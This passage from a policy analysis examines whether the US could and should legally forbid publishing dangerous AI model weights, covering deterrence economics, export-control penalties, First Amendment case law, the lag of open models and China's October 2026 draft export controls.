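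The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on that cost, citing people such as Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler, who did great good by defying the authorities around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks, but reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so a bias toward acting alone could have helped correct this.

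But the essay makes an exception for weapons technology, where its author thinks that people already understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are a minor factor. This suggests limiting any legal duty to models with specific, serious dangers. It also makes commercial incentives more important, because a company may publish for profit even if it judges the risks correctly.

### What a penalty would change

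Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a trailing developer gets 4 from publishing its weights and 1 from keeping them closed, so it gains 3 by publishing. A penalty would reverse that choice if its expected value, meaning its size multiplied by the chance that it is imposed, exceeded 3. For example, a certain penalty of 5 would leave the developer with −1 if it published, compared with 1 if it stayed closed.

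The government would almost certainly notice an open publication. Most of the benefits of publishing also require the developer to put its name on the model, as Meta did when it listed the sites where people could download Muse Spark Open. A penalty slightly above 3 would therefore be enough to deter publication.

A quiet transfer to a foreign company is much harder to find. If it also gained the developer 3 and BIS caught one case in ten, a penalty of 5 would amount to an expected penalty of only 0.5. The penalty would have to exceed 30 to deter the transfer. BIS would struggle to find many such cases. According to Torres Trade Law, Kessler has argued that the agency's investigators already have more cases and leads than they can handle. The administration has asked Congress to raise BIS's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

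Theft needs a different remedy, because developers do not choose to have their weights stolen. A penalty for weak security could make them protect the weights better, but it would do little to deter a thief working for a foreign government.

**Coverage.** A developer outside the law's reach expects no penalty and still gains 3 by publishing. Suppose the law covers seven of the ten developers in the earlier example and all seven comply. The other three each still have a 5% chance of publishing, so the chance that at least one does is 14%, compared with 40% for all ten. All of the remaining risk comes from developers the law cannot reach, and some foreign developers already publish strong models.

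The law could cover hosting platforms and cloud companies as well as developers. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people usually get open models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon and Google, and that a US ban could reach all of these companies. Such a ban would make a dangerous model harder for ordinary users to find. It would do less to stop a determined group that has its own computers and gets a copy from an offshore site.

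A legal penalty deters less if the developer doubts that the law will keep being enforced. Suppose the penalty is 5, but the developer sees an even chance that a new administration will drop the case. The expected penalty falls to 2.5, which is too low to deter publication. This is a realistic worry because the January 2025 rule was short-lived.

A more cautious developer might keep the weights closed and wait for repeal. If publishing is worth only 3 by then because the model has aged, that is still better than 1. The law would then only have delayed publication, though a delay could be useful if it gave people time to prepare defenses. The developer would also have less reason to build a hosted business around the model, and without one it would gain even less from keeping the weights private.

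### The penalties in export law

A duty not to publish could use the penalties in the Export Control Reform Act. Given the exclusion for published material, they do not apply to publishing weights today. For violations of the current rules, the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section and BIS's *Penalties* page set out the following:

- **Criminal penalties** for willful violations are a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison for individuals, or both.
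- **Civil fines** can reach $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.
- **Loss of export privileges** bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the export regulations, and forbids others to take part in such transactions with it.
- **Forfeiture** after a criminal conviction can take the proceeds of the violation and property used to commit it.

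BIS set the $374,474 figure in January 2025. The government normally raises such fines every year for inflation, but Baker McKenzie reports that the White House budget office canceled the 2026 adjustment.

The civil fine would do little to deter a developer from publishing its weights for free. The fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, but that may be zero when the developer has made no sale. The maximum would then be $374,474 for each violation, which is trivial for a company that can train a frontier model. BIS might try to count every download as a separate violation or assign a value to the weights, but the developer would dispute both.

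*To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, a bill by Senators Kennedy and Kim, would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. It does not mention AI. The multiple adds nothing when the transaction has no value, so the bill would make little difference here. David Peters, who runs enforcement at BIS, has told Congress that the current fines are too low even for ordinary cases, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*.

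Prison and the loss of export privileges are much more serious threats. No executive could treat a possible prison sentence as a routine business expense, and a company that lost its export privileges could struggle to get equipment or serve customers abroad. But prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was willful, and a government might hesitate to cripple one of its country's main AI companies.

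Punishing a developer after publication does not bring the weights back, but BIS can also act before a violation. If one is imminent, BIS can issue a temporary denial order without hearing the company first. The order lasts up to 180 days and BIS can renew it. If developers had a legal duty not to publish weights, such an order could stop a release announced in advance, as Meta did two months ahead with Muse Spark 1.2. It would not stop a developer that uploaded the file without warning.

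### Assurance that rivals are bound

A law can change behavior even if BIS never fines anyone. Some developers may want to keep their weights closed if their rivals do too. In a modified version of the earlier example, staying closed is worth 5 to a developer if all its rivals stay closed, because it can then charge for a hosted service, and 1 if any rival publishes. Publishing is still worth 4.

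Such a developer will hold back only if it is more than 75% sure that all its rivals will. If it has nine rivals, each with a 5% chance of publishing, it can be only 63% sure that they will all hold back. Staying closed is then worth about 3.5 on average, so the developer publishes, even though it would have preferred that nobody did. The other nine can reason the same way, so restraint may collapse even though each would probably have held back.

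If a law reduced each rival's chance of publishing to 1%, the developer could be 91% sure that they would all hold back. Staying closed would then be worth about 4.7, which is more than 4 even without a penalty for the developer itself. Private promises can provide the same assurance if rivals believe them, but a company can withdraw a promise whenever its strategy changes. The law would have to cover most of the serious competitors to provide this assurance. A developer that gains from publishing whatever its rivals do would also need to face the penalty.

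A legal duty would also help a developer justify withholding a model. Investors may ask a struggling company why it is passing up free publicity and millions of users, and its managers can cite a legal prohibition much more easily than they can defend an unpopular judgment about risk. A bank that wants its own copy of the weights can threaten to go to a competitor, but the threat won't work if the same law binds the competitor.

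Government pressure gives managers a weaker justification for withholding a model than a law would. MacCarthy considers the federal review of new models "voluntary in name only", because companies that refuse face the threat of export controls. A manager can cite this threat to investors, but cannot show them a rule that binds every competitor. The review apparently leaves out open-weight models, so it gives developers little assurance about publication.

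### Private norms, lobbying and incumbents

A law could weaken stricter private rules. Bostrom and colleagues recount how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. In AI, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them. If a statute set a lower standard, a company might decide to meet only that standard. If the fine for breaking the law were small, managers might also choose to publish and pay it.

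This is a good reason to make the legal duty a minimum that companies can exceed, but a weaker reason to have no duty. The microbiologists needed to hold back for less than a year, while AI developers would have to hold back for as long as their models remained dangerous. A company that gives its board power over releases can also usually take that power away.

Lobbying is harder to avoid. MacCarthy attributes the exclusion of open models from the federal review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group. Closed developers lobby too. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked the government for help against large-scale distillation of their models, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). A binding law would give all these companies more reason to try to influence its definitions, and an exemption for one type of developer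 could remove much of the assurance the law was meant to provide.

Companies already lobby over voluntary arrangements, some of which officials negotiate in private. A statute would at least put any exemptions in writing, where critics could challenge them.

A ban on publishing would also protect the leading companies from the competition that open models bring. Zuckerberg makes a version of this argument, and Meta has an interest in it. Fight for the Future (2026), an advocacy group that has campaigned against Meta's business model, agrees with him on this point and calls open AI vital for preventing a few oligarchs from controlling everything. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* also favors a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools can spread widely.

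These critics have a strong case against banning open weights above a fixed level of training compute, because such a ban would cover more models every year, including harmless ones from smaller companies. A duty limited to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would leave most open models unrestricted and would also stop a leading company from publishing a dangerous one.

Even a narrow duty to withhold weights would give the leading companies some protection from competition, since they can sell hosted access to a dangerous model while a weaker company may have no good way to profit from one. The duty could limit this advantage by ending for any model that adds little to the risk from models people can already download, though the leading companies would have a strong incentive to argue that the added risk was still significant.

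## Would US courts allow the government to forbid publishing weights?

US courts would probably allow a ban on publishing weights if Congress passed a law limited to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities and gave developers a quick way to challenge decisions in court. A ban that BIS imposed on its own under existing export law would be easier to overturn. Both are predictions, because no court has decided whether model weights are speech or whether export law applies to publishing them. The Supreme Court has not even decided whether computer code is speech.

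### Could BIS act without Congress?

BIS could amend its exclusion for published material so that it no longer covers weights. But an agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and it is uncertain whether ECRA gives BIS power over publication.

BIS could reasonably argue that ECRA covers publishing weights. The statute applies to technology in intangible form, and a public upload makes the file available to anyone abroad. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, writes that lawmakers drafted the statute broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively, and expects courts to uphold agencies' export decisions. BIS could also point to the 1990s, when officials applied export rules to academics who wanted to publish encryption code.

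However, the Supreme Court has since made it harder for agencies to find new powers in existing statutes. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses two of its decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Judges may still find an agency's reading persuasive, depending partly on whether the agency has been consistent. BIS has long left published material alone, so a sudden change would make its reading less persuasive.

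Mark and Scher conclude that no agency could restrict open weights without an explicit grant of authority from Congress. One reason they give is that existing laws suit this purpose badly. The Defense Production Act, for example, helps the president secure scarce supplies for national defense, but weights are too easy to copy to be scarce. ECRA fits better because Congress wrote it to restrict transfers, but it does not mention publishing AI models. On a May 2026 Lawfare podcast, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball discussed why the executive branch lacks clear authority to make developers submit models for vetting before release.

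BIS would also have trouble using an export statute to control what Americans share with one another. A developer that let only verified US citizens living in the United States download its weights would have exported nothing, so a ban under ECRA might not apply. This kind of screening is possible. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printed guns, refuses to send them abroad. But any American who had downloaded the weights could repost them. That person would be breaking the export ban, but the weights would then be public. A ban on publishing weights to anyone, including Americans, would therefore probably need a new statute.

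### What the First Amendment requires

A new statute would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". A court would first ask whether publishing weights counts as speech. If not, the government needs only a rational reason for the restriction, which it could easily give. If so, the result depends largely on how closely the court examines the law.

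Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to rules that restrict speech regardless of its content. The government must show that the rule serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that single out a subject or opinion. The government must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Mark and Scher give the example of public service announcements. A ban on showing cannabis in them would face strict scrutiny, while a ban on broadcasting any of them after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny.

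Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". As Mark and Scher explain, a general appeal to national security is not enough.

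In 1979, a federal judge found this kind of danger and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material, so no higher court reviewed the decision. Mark and Scher point out that the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do, whereas the evidence about AI was more speculative when they wrote in 2025. To block a particular model, the government would need convincing test results showing what that model lets people do.

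Prosecuting a developer after publication would be ordinary punishment, but it would come too late to keep the weights private. A temporary denial order could stop an announced release, but if weights are speech, the order would be the kind of advance ban that courts distrust most.

### The encryption cases

The best-known precedents for treating code as speech come from challenges to export controls on encryption software. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a case about gun-printing files, a federal appeals court reviewed those precedents in detail and found that they support a narrower principle than "code is speech".

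Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. Export rules required him to get a license first. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in his favor. The panel reasoned that cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The panel expressed no opinion on machine-readable object code, because it had no evidence that people used object code to express anything.

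The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case. Before they could rule, the government settled and let Bernstein post his code, as Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. The panel's opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts have often cited it.

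*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent, but only in the four states covered by the Sixth Circuit: Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Another professor, Peter Junger, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption source code on his website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can. It chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were constitutional.

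The Second Circuit went further toward protecting code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). Corley had posted a program online, in both source and object code, that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court treated both forms as speech when one programmer shares them with another, but it upheld the law against distributing the program because the law targeted the code's function rather than its expressive content. This is probably the most helpful precedent for a ban on publishing weights, because the government won even though the court accepted that the posting was speech.

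### The gun-printing files

Defense Distributed's files include designs for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to any resident who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, including over the internet. The company challenged the law, and on February 12, 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, rejected its claim.

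Krause, writing for the court, held that code can be speech but that courts cannot assume it is. The person claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A court should consider whether the code is in source or object form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything.

The court also rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, because playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can make a machine do something without communicating anything to a person. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: robbing a bank is an effective way to teach someone how to do it, but nobody has a First Amendment right to rob a bank. The court also cited decisions that treat aeronautical charts as products, more like a compass than a book, even though they are full of information.

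The Third Circuit did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because Defense Distributed had listed many file types without explaining how people used them or what ideas they conveyed, and had declined an invitation to add those details. The court held only that purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use is unprotected. *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards, 2026) describes the holding more broadly, as saying that "pure code" is unprotected.

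A developer challenging a ban on publishing weights would need a stronger First Amendment argument than Defense Distributed made. Weights look more functional than source code, since no person writes them and most people download them to run the model. But a university lab that posts weights so that others can study how a model works could point to a specific exchange of ideas. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the First Amendment might protect the lab's upload but not a company's sale of the same file.

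The law on this point could soon change. The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, according to the Supreme Court's docket page, *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The Court told New Jersey to respond by October 26, but Edwards notes that this can happen even if only one justice is interested. A broad ruling for the company would make a ban on publishing weights harder to defend. But the company also asked the Court to decide whether the case belongs in Texas, and a ruling on that question alone would not change the law on code.

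### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the source code of a small model, but even an expert cannot learn much by reading its weights. Weights might resemble scientific data, such as seismograph readings, which the First Amendment may protect. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run a model, not to describe the world.

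He allows for two exceptions. The First Amendment would apply if someone posted weights as a protest against AI regulation, though the government could still win. A ban on sharing weights might also violate users' rights if it left them unable to use the model at all. Most people use hosted models and do not need the weights, so this exception would rarely matter. But it gives the government a reason to leave hosted access open, because a ban on publication alone would be easier to defend than an order that withdraws the model entirely, like the one in June 2026.

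Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model's weights represent the speech it was trained on. Developers choose that speech carefully. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech can itself be expressive, even when a company uses algorithms to do it. Paradis sees no good reason to treat curating training data differently.

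He also answers the objection that weights cannot be speech because nobody can read them. A digital photograph, he points out, is also a list of numbers until software turns it into an image, and it is still speech. This is a good answer to that objection, but it is less convincing against the claim that people use weights mainly as a tool. A photograph file reproduces one picture that its maker chose, while a model can produce endless answers that its developer never saw, including working code for a cyberattack.

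Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that AI outputs should be protected because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and design guardrails. But these reasons more directly support a right to use a model than a right to own a copy of it, because a user who can ask a hosted model the same questions still receives the information.

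Mark and Scher distinguish weights from the algorithms used to train and run a model. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with one another, but not the weights, which nobody discusses number by number. They compare weights to object code and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel left that question open, so although the comparison may be right, it has less legal support than they suggest. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents the project as a starting point for further work.

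The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represented Bernstein and still maintains that code is speech. Responding to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, it argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as restricting encryption did. EFF reads the encryption cases generously, since the Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion and the Sixth Circuit never decided whether the export rules were valid. Its objection to controls imposed "without clear and fair standards" is stronger. EFF also accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited regulation.

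In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) proposes that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. With experts this divided, that seems a sensible precaution. If Congress leaves the protections out and a court later decides that weights are speech, the court could suspend the whole scheme. Developers could then publish models that the law had kept private, and those models would stay public even if the government later won on appeal.

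### Posting weights online and sending them privately

These views lead to different results for a ban on posting weights online and a license requirement for sending them privately to a foreign company. The table applies each author's reasoning to both.

| View | Ban on posting weights online | License for a private transfer abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein | Usually allowed, with exceptions for protest and for users who would lose the model | Usually allowed |
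| Paradis | Strict scrutiny for language models | Strict scrutiny for language models, but a narrow rule is easier to write |
| Mark and Scher | Probably allowed, but safer as a licensing system with safeguards | Probably allowed, with the same safeguards |
| EFF | Raises serious speech concerns | Also suspect if officials have no clear standards |
| Vagle | If the law allows licensed releases, it should include speech protections | The license should include speech protections |

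The government's position is stronger when weights are transferred privately. A company that buys weights usually wants to run the model, and the seller is delivering a product to a known customer. Mark and Scher cite *United States v. Alavi* (2008), in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the court let the prosecution go ahead.

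Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A charity wanted to teach law and peaceful conflict resolution to two groups that the government had designated as terrorist organizations. The Supreme Court accepted that the teaching was speech but upheld the ban on it, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could also justify restrictions on open release, since a dangerous open model would help terrorists too. But the reasoning fits a private transfer of weights much better, because the charity wanted to help particular groups directly, while a developer that posts weights online offers them to everybody, most of whom are harmless.

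A ban on posting would also affect far more legitimate activity. Small companies, hobbyists and researchers who study models would lose access to the weights, and any of them might sue. The government could still rely on *Corley*, but it would have to explain why less restrictive measures, such as releasing the weights only to vetted researchers, would not be enough.

### How the definition of a dangerous model affects the case

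Congress could define the covered models by what they can do or by how much training compute they used, and each choice creates a legal problem. A law limited to models that can help people make biological weapons would leave most developers alone, as narrow tailoring requires. But officials would have to judge a model largely by the text it produces. Mark and Scher warn that a court might therefore decide the law restricts speech because of its content, and apply strict scrutiny.

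A compute threshold like the 10^26 operations in the January 2025 rule would avoid this problem, because it applies regardless of what a model outputs. The government could then argue for intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy, but it might still fail because compute is a poor guide to a model's dangers. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny anyway, since he thinks limits on a language model's size burden the speech the model represents.

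A law based on a model's abilities still seems legally safer than one based on computing power. Courts have upheld some national security laws under strict scrutiny, and the government could support each decision with test results. It would find it much harder to justify banning a harmless poetry model just because the developer had used a lot of computing power.

### Safeguards for a licensing law

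Courts sometimes accept a law that requires permission before speaking if it limits officials' discretion and lets applicants get before a judge quickly. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a challenge to a law requiring a state board to approve films before theaters could show them. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from this and later cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A law that regulates only the time, place or manner of speech, without regard to content, does not have to meet all four, but Congress could not be sure that a court would treat a law on weights that way.

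Clear standards keep officials from refusing a license because they dislike the developer. In the New Jersey case, the Third Circuit found the gun-file law clear enough because it depends on a factual question, whether someone can use the file to program a 3D printer to make a gun. A law on weights could similarly depend on whether a model gives a person without specialist training substantial help with making a biological weapon, and specify the tests for determining this. A standard such as "unacceptable risk" would leave much more to an official's opinion. Commerce set no criteria for reimposing the controls on Anthropic's models, which left it the kind of discretion that courts distrust.

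A deadline prevents a regulator from blocking a release by never deciding. Suppose the law gives the regulator 30 days to test a model and 10 more to ask a court to block publication. The developer must keep the weights private during that time, but may publish afterward if the regulator does nothing. If the deadline is very short, testers might miss a dangerous ability. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers, when they apply, to hand over their own test results and give the testers access to the model.

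The burden of proof would require a bigger change from existing practice. The January 2025 rule set a presumption of denial for many foreign recipients. Under *Freedman*, the government would instead have to prove that it should stop the release. This would protect developers from restrictions based on vague fears, but if a regulator strongly suspected that a model was dangerous and could not prove it, the regulator would have to allow a release that could not be reversed. How much proof a court would demand may be the most important unsettled question for a law of this kind.

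Congress would also have to provide for prompt judicial review, since ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review. A developer could still sue on the grounds that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but such a lawsuit can take years. Defense Distributed first sued over New Jersey's actions in 2018 and was still asking for a ruling on its files in 2026. A licensing law could require a judge to hear the case within weeks and to examine classified test results in private. The weights would have to stay secure while the case was pending, because a leak would leave the court little to protect, as the government found in the *Progressive* case.

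## Would withholding hold if developers in other countries publish?

Withholding would at present hold for a few months. Chinese developers publish the weights of models that trail the best American hosted models by roughly three to seven months, depending on what the tests measure. A dangerous ability that US companies keep on their own servers will therefore probably be free to download within a year.

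US law can do little to stop developers in other countries from publishing weights. It binds developers in the United States and, through controls on chips, some developers elsewhere. Even the January 2025 rule, now repealed, let foreign developers publish weights they had trained on controlled chips. The remaining chip controls can slow a foreign developer's training, but they don't stop the developer from posting the finished model online.

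### How far behind open models are

In early 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability. Their scores differed by about as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its research, puts the gap at six to seven months as of October 2026.

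Researchers usually calculate such a lag by looking back in time, a method that Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, explains:

1. Give open and closed models the same tests and combine the results into one score.
2. Take the score of the best open model.
3. Find the date when a closed model first reached that score.
4. Count the time since that date.

Suppose the best open model scores 60 on December 1, and a closed model first scored 60 on September 1. The lag is three months, whether the best closed model now scores 62 or 80.

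A lag in months can therefore give a different impression from a gap in points. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* sets the best result of each period at 100 and scores other models against it. In December 2024, the Chinese open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had come out that May, so the lag was about seven months.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's scores without making it more useful to an attacker. If so, the shorter estimates somewhat understate the gap.

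The lag in general ability has been fairly steady. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average of three months on the same index, close to its 2026 figure of four.

In cybersecurity the trend is less clear. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in its tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two groups used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

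All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. A developer that tests a model privately for two months before launch has had it two months longer than the measured lag. The extra time helps defense only if someone outside the company, such as a government tester or a software maker, learns what the model can do.

### What three or seven months would buy

Suppose an American company releases a hosted model on January 1 that finds software flaws much better than any earlier model, and keeps the weights private. If downloadable models lag hosted ones by three months, anyone can download an equally good model around April 1, or around August 1 if the lag is seven months.

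Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If defenders use the hosted model to find flaws on the first day, the 90 days end just as the open model appears in April. Users are still exposed if a flaw is found later or if they are slow to install the fix. By August, defenders have had time for two full rounds of fixes, with about a month to spare.

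Even a finished fix can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates reached users. It did this for six releases, at costs on the order of $1,000. The fixes were already public in the browser's code, so the model could infer the flaws from them. Defenders who gain a few months from withholding also need to get updates to users much faster.

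The same delay is worth less for biology. Vaccines and better screening of DNA orders can take years, so seven months would cover only the first part of the work. In 2025, BIS set chip quotas to keep foreign data centers about 12 months behind. A lag of three to seven months is a quarter to just over half of that.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued during the June export order that withholding was already pointless because freely available models had closed the gap. He read a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States and four allies, as a sign that the agencies no longer thought they could keep AI's offensive cyber abilities from malicious users. His conclusion is too strong if open models still lag by four to seven months. But The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports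 AISI's warning that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

The delay also applies to each new advance. As long as open models stay six months behind, the latest six months of progress are available only through hosts that can monitor users and repair safeguards. When models improve quickly, that progress can include the most dangerous abilities any model has.

Probably very little of this depends on American law at the moment. The two leading open models that AISI tested are both Chinese, and people could have downloaded them even if the United States had banned every American open-weight release this year. A US ban would mainly guard against a leading American company publishing its best model, which would immediately cut the lag from several months to nothing.

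### China's draft control

The Chinese government has started to claim authority over the models that set this limit. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. The official text, in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), proposes 40 additions, 23 of them in AI.

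The thresholds are in an annex. According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, the core technology of a large model would need an export license if the model meets any one of three tests:

- It involves at least 10^26 operations of computing.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first test uses the same number as the American rule. The second is much easier to check, because anyone who has the file can count its parameters, while only the developer knows exactly how much compute it used. The second also covers models the first would miss. If training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens, a 2-trillion-parameter model that uses 50 billion parameters for each token would need about 333 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^26 operations. Science and Technology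 Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) puts Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion parameters, so the model meets the second test's threshold whatever its training compute.

The third test depends on how a model ranks against its competitors. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, too few for the second test, but Rong places it in the top ten. A model that qualifies only by its rank would no longer be controlled once enough better models appeared, while one that passes either fixed test would stay controlled however outdated it became.

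Training data can also bring a model under the draft. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would need an export license, and the ministries would ban exports of one trained on "core data", the most sensitive class. For AI agents, the draft sets tests such as whether the agent can handle at least 200 outside software tools and choose the right one 90% of the time. These tests measure how advanced the technology is but are a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

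The draft would, however, ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) quotes the ministry's spokesperson as saying that such tools could threaten national security and humanity if non-state groups got them. Yet EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the weights of GLM-5.3, the model that wrote the Firefox attacks, became available for download within days of the draft.

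China also wants to keep valuable technology from foreign buyers. Rong traces part of the policy to Manus, an AI agent company that developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. China's planning agency blocked the sale in April 2026, and in August Manus announced it would stay independent.

### What already applies

The new license requirements and bans are still a draft. The ministries took comments until November 15. But a temporary duty to register has applied since October 16 and lasts until the revised list takes effect. It covers exports that were already under way. Xinhua's text gives four cases in which a company must register before exporting a listed technology:

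- It transfers ownership to someone abroad.
- It licenses the technology for use abroad.
- The technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity.
- The commerce ministry tells it to register.

The last case gives the ministry something like an is-informed letter, though so far the company only has to register. The company must report who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what expected price.

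Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, but a first release is not. According to Xie and Huang, the spokesperson listed open-sourcing among the exports that would get an automatic license, so a company could in practice apply and go ahead.

This burden is small, but it is an important difference from the American rule, under which a developer could publish without telling BIS. Under the Chinese draft, the government would know about a covered release beforehand. If it later decided some models were too dangerous to publish, it could replace the automatic license with a real review and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

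By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The news came from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that companies could carry on business "as usual". The two quick clearances show that the government was in no hurry to stop open releases, though it might respond differently to a model that worried it.

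Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 shows how the draft would treat a closed model. It has more than 2 trillion parameters, and its weights are private. Baidu would need a license to install the model on a customer's servers in Singapore. It could expect an automatic license to run the model on its own cloud servers there, and it would need no license if the customer only sent questions to the model in China. Baidu could also publish the weights under an automatic license, and the customer could then download them. As under the American rule, publishing the weights to everyone would be easier than transferring them privately to one company.

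| | US rule of January 2025 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sending weights out of the US or on to other recipients abroad, or giving some foreign persons access to them | Moving technology out of China by sale, license, foreign takeover or installation on servers abroad |
| Item | Closed weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations | Core technology of models with 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking |
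| Open weights | Exempt, including a first release | Exempt once public; automatic license for a first release |
| Access to hosted models | Free | Free |
| Status | Never enforced; repealed November 19, 2026 | Draft, with temporary registration in force |

The June 2026 order to Anthropic went further on access than anything in either column, a step Mayer Brown calls novel. China's spokesperson ruled out controls on access through apps, websites and programming interfaces.

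### Should the United States ban Chinese open models?

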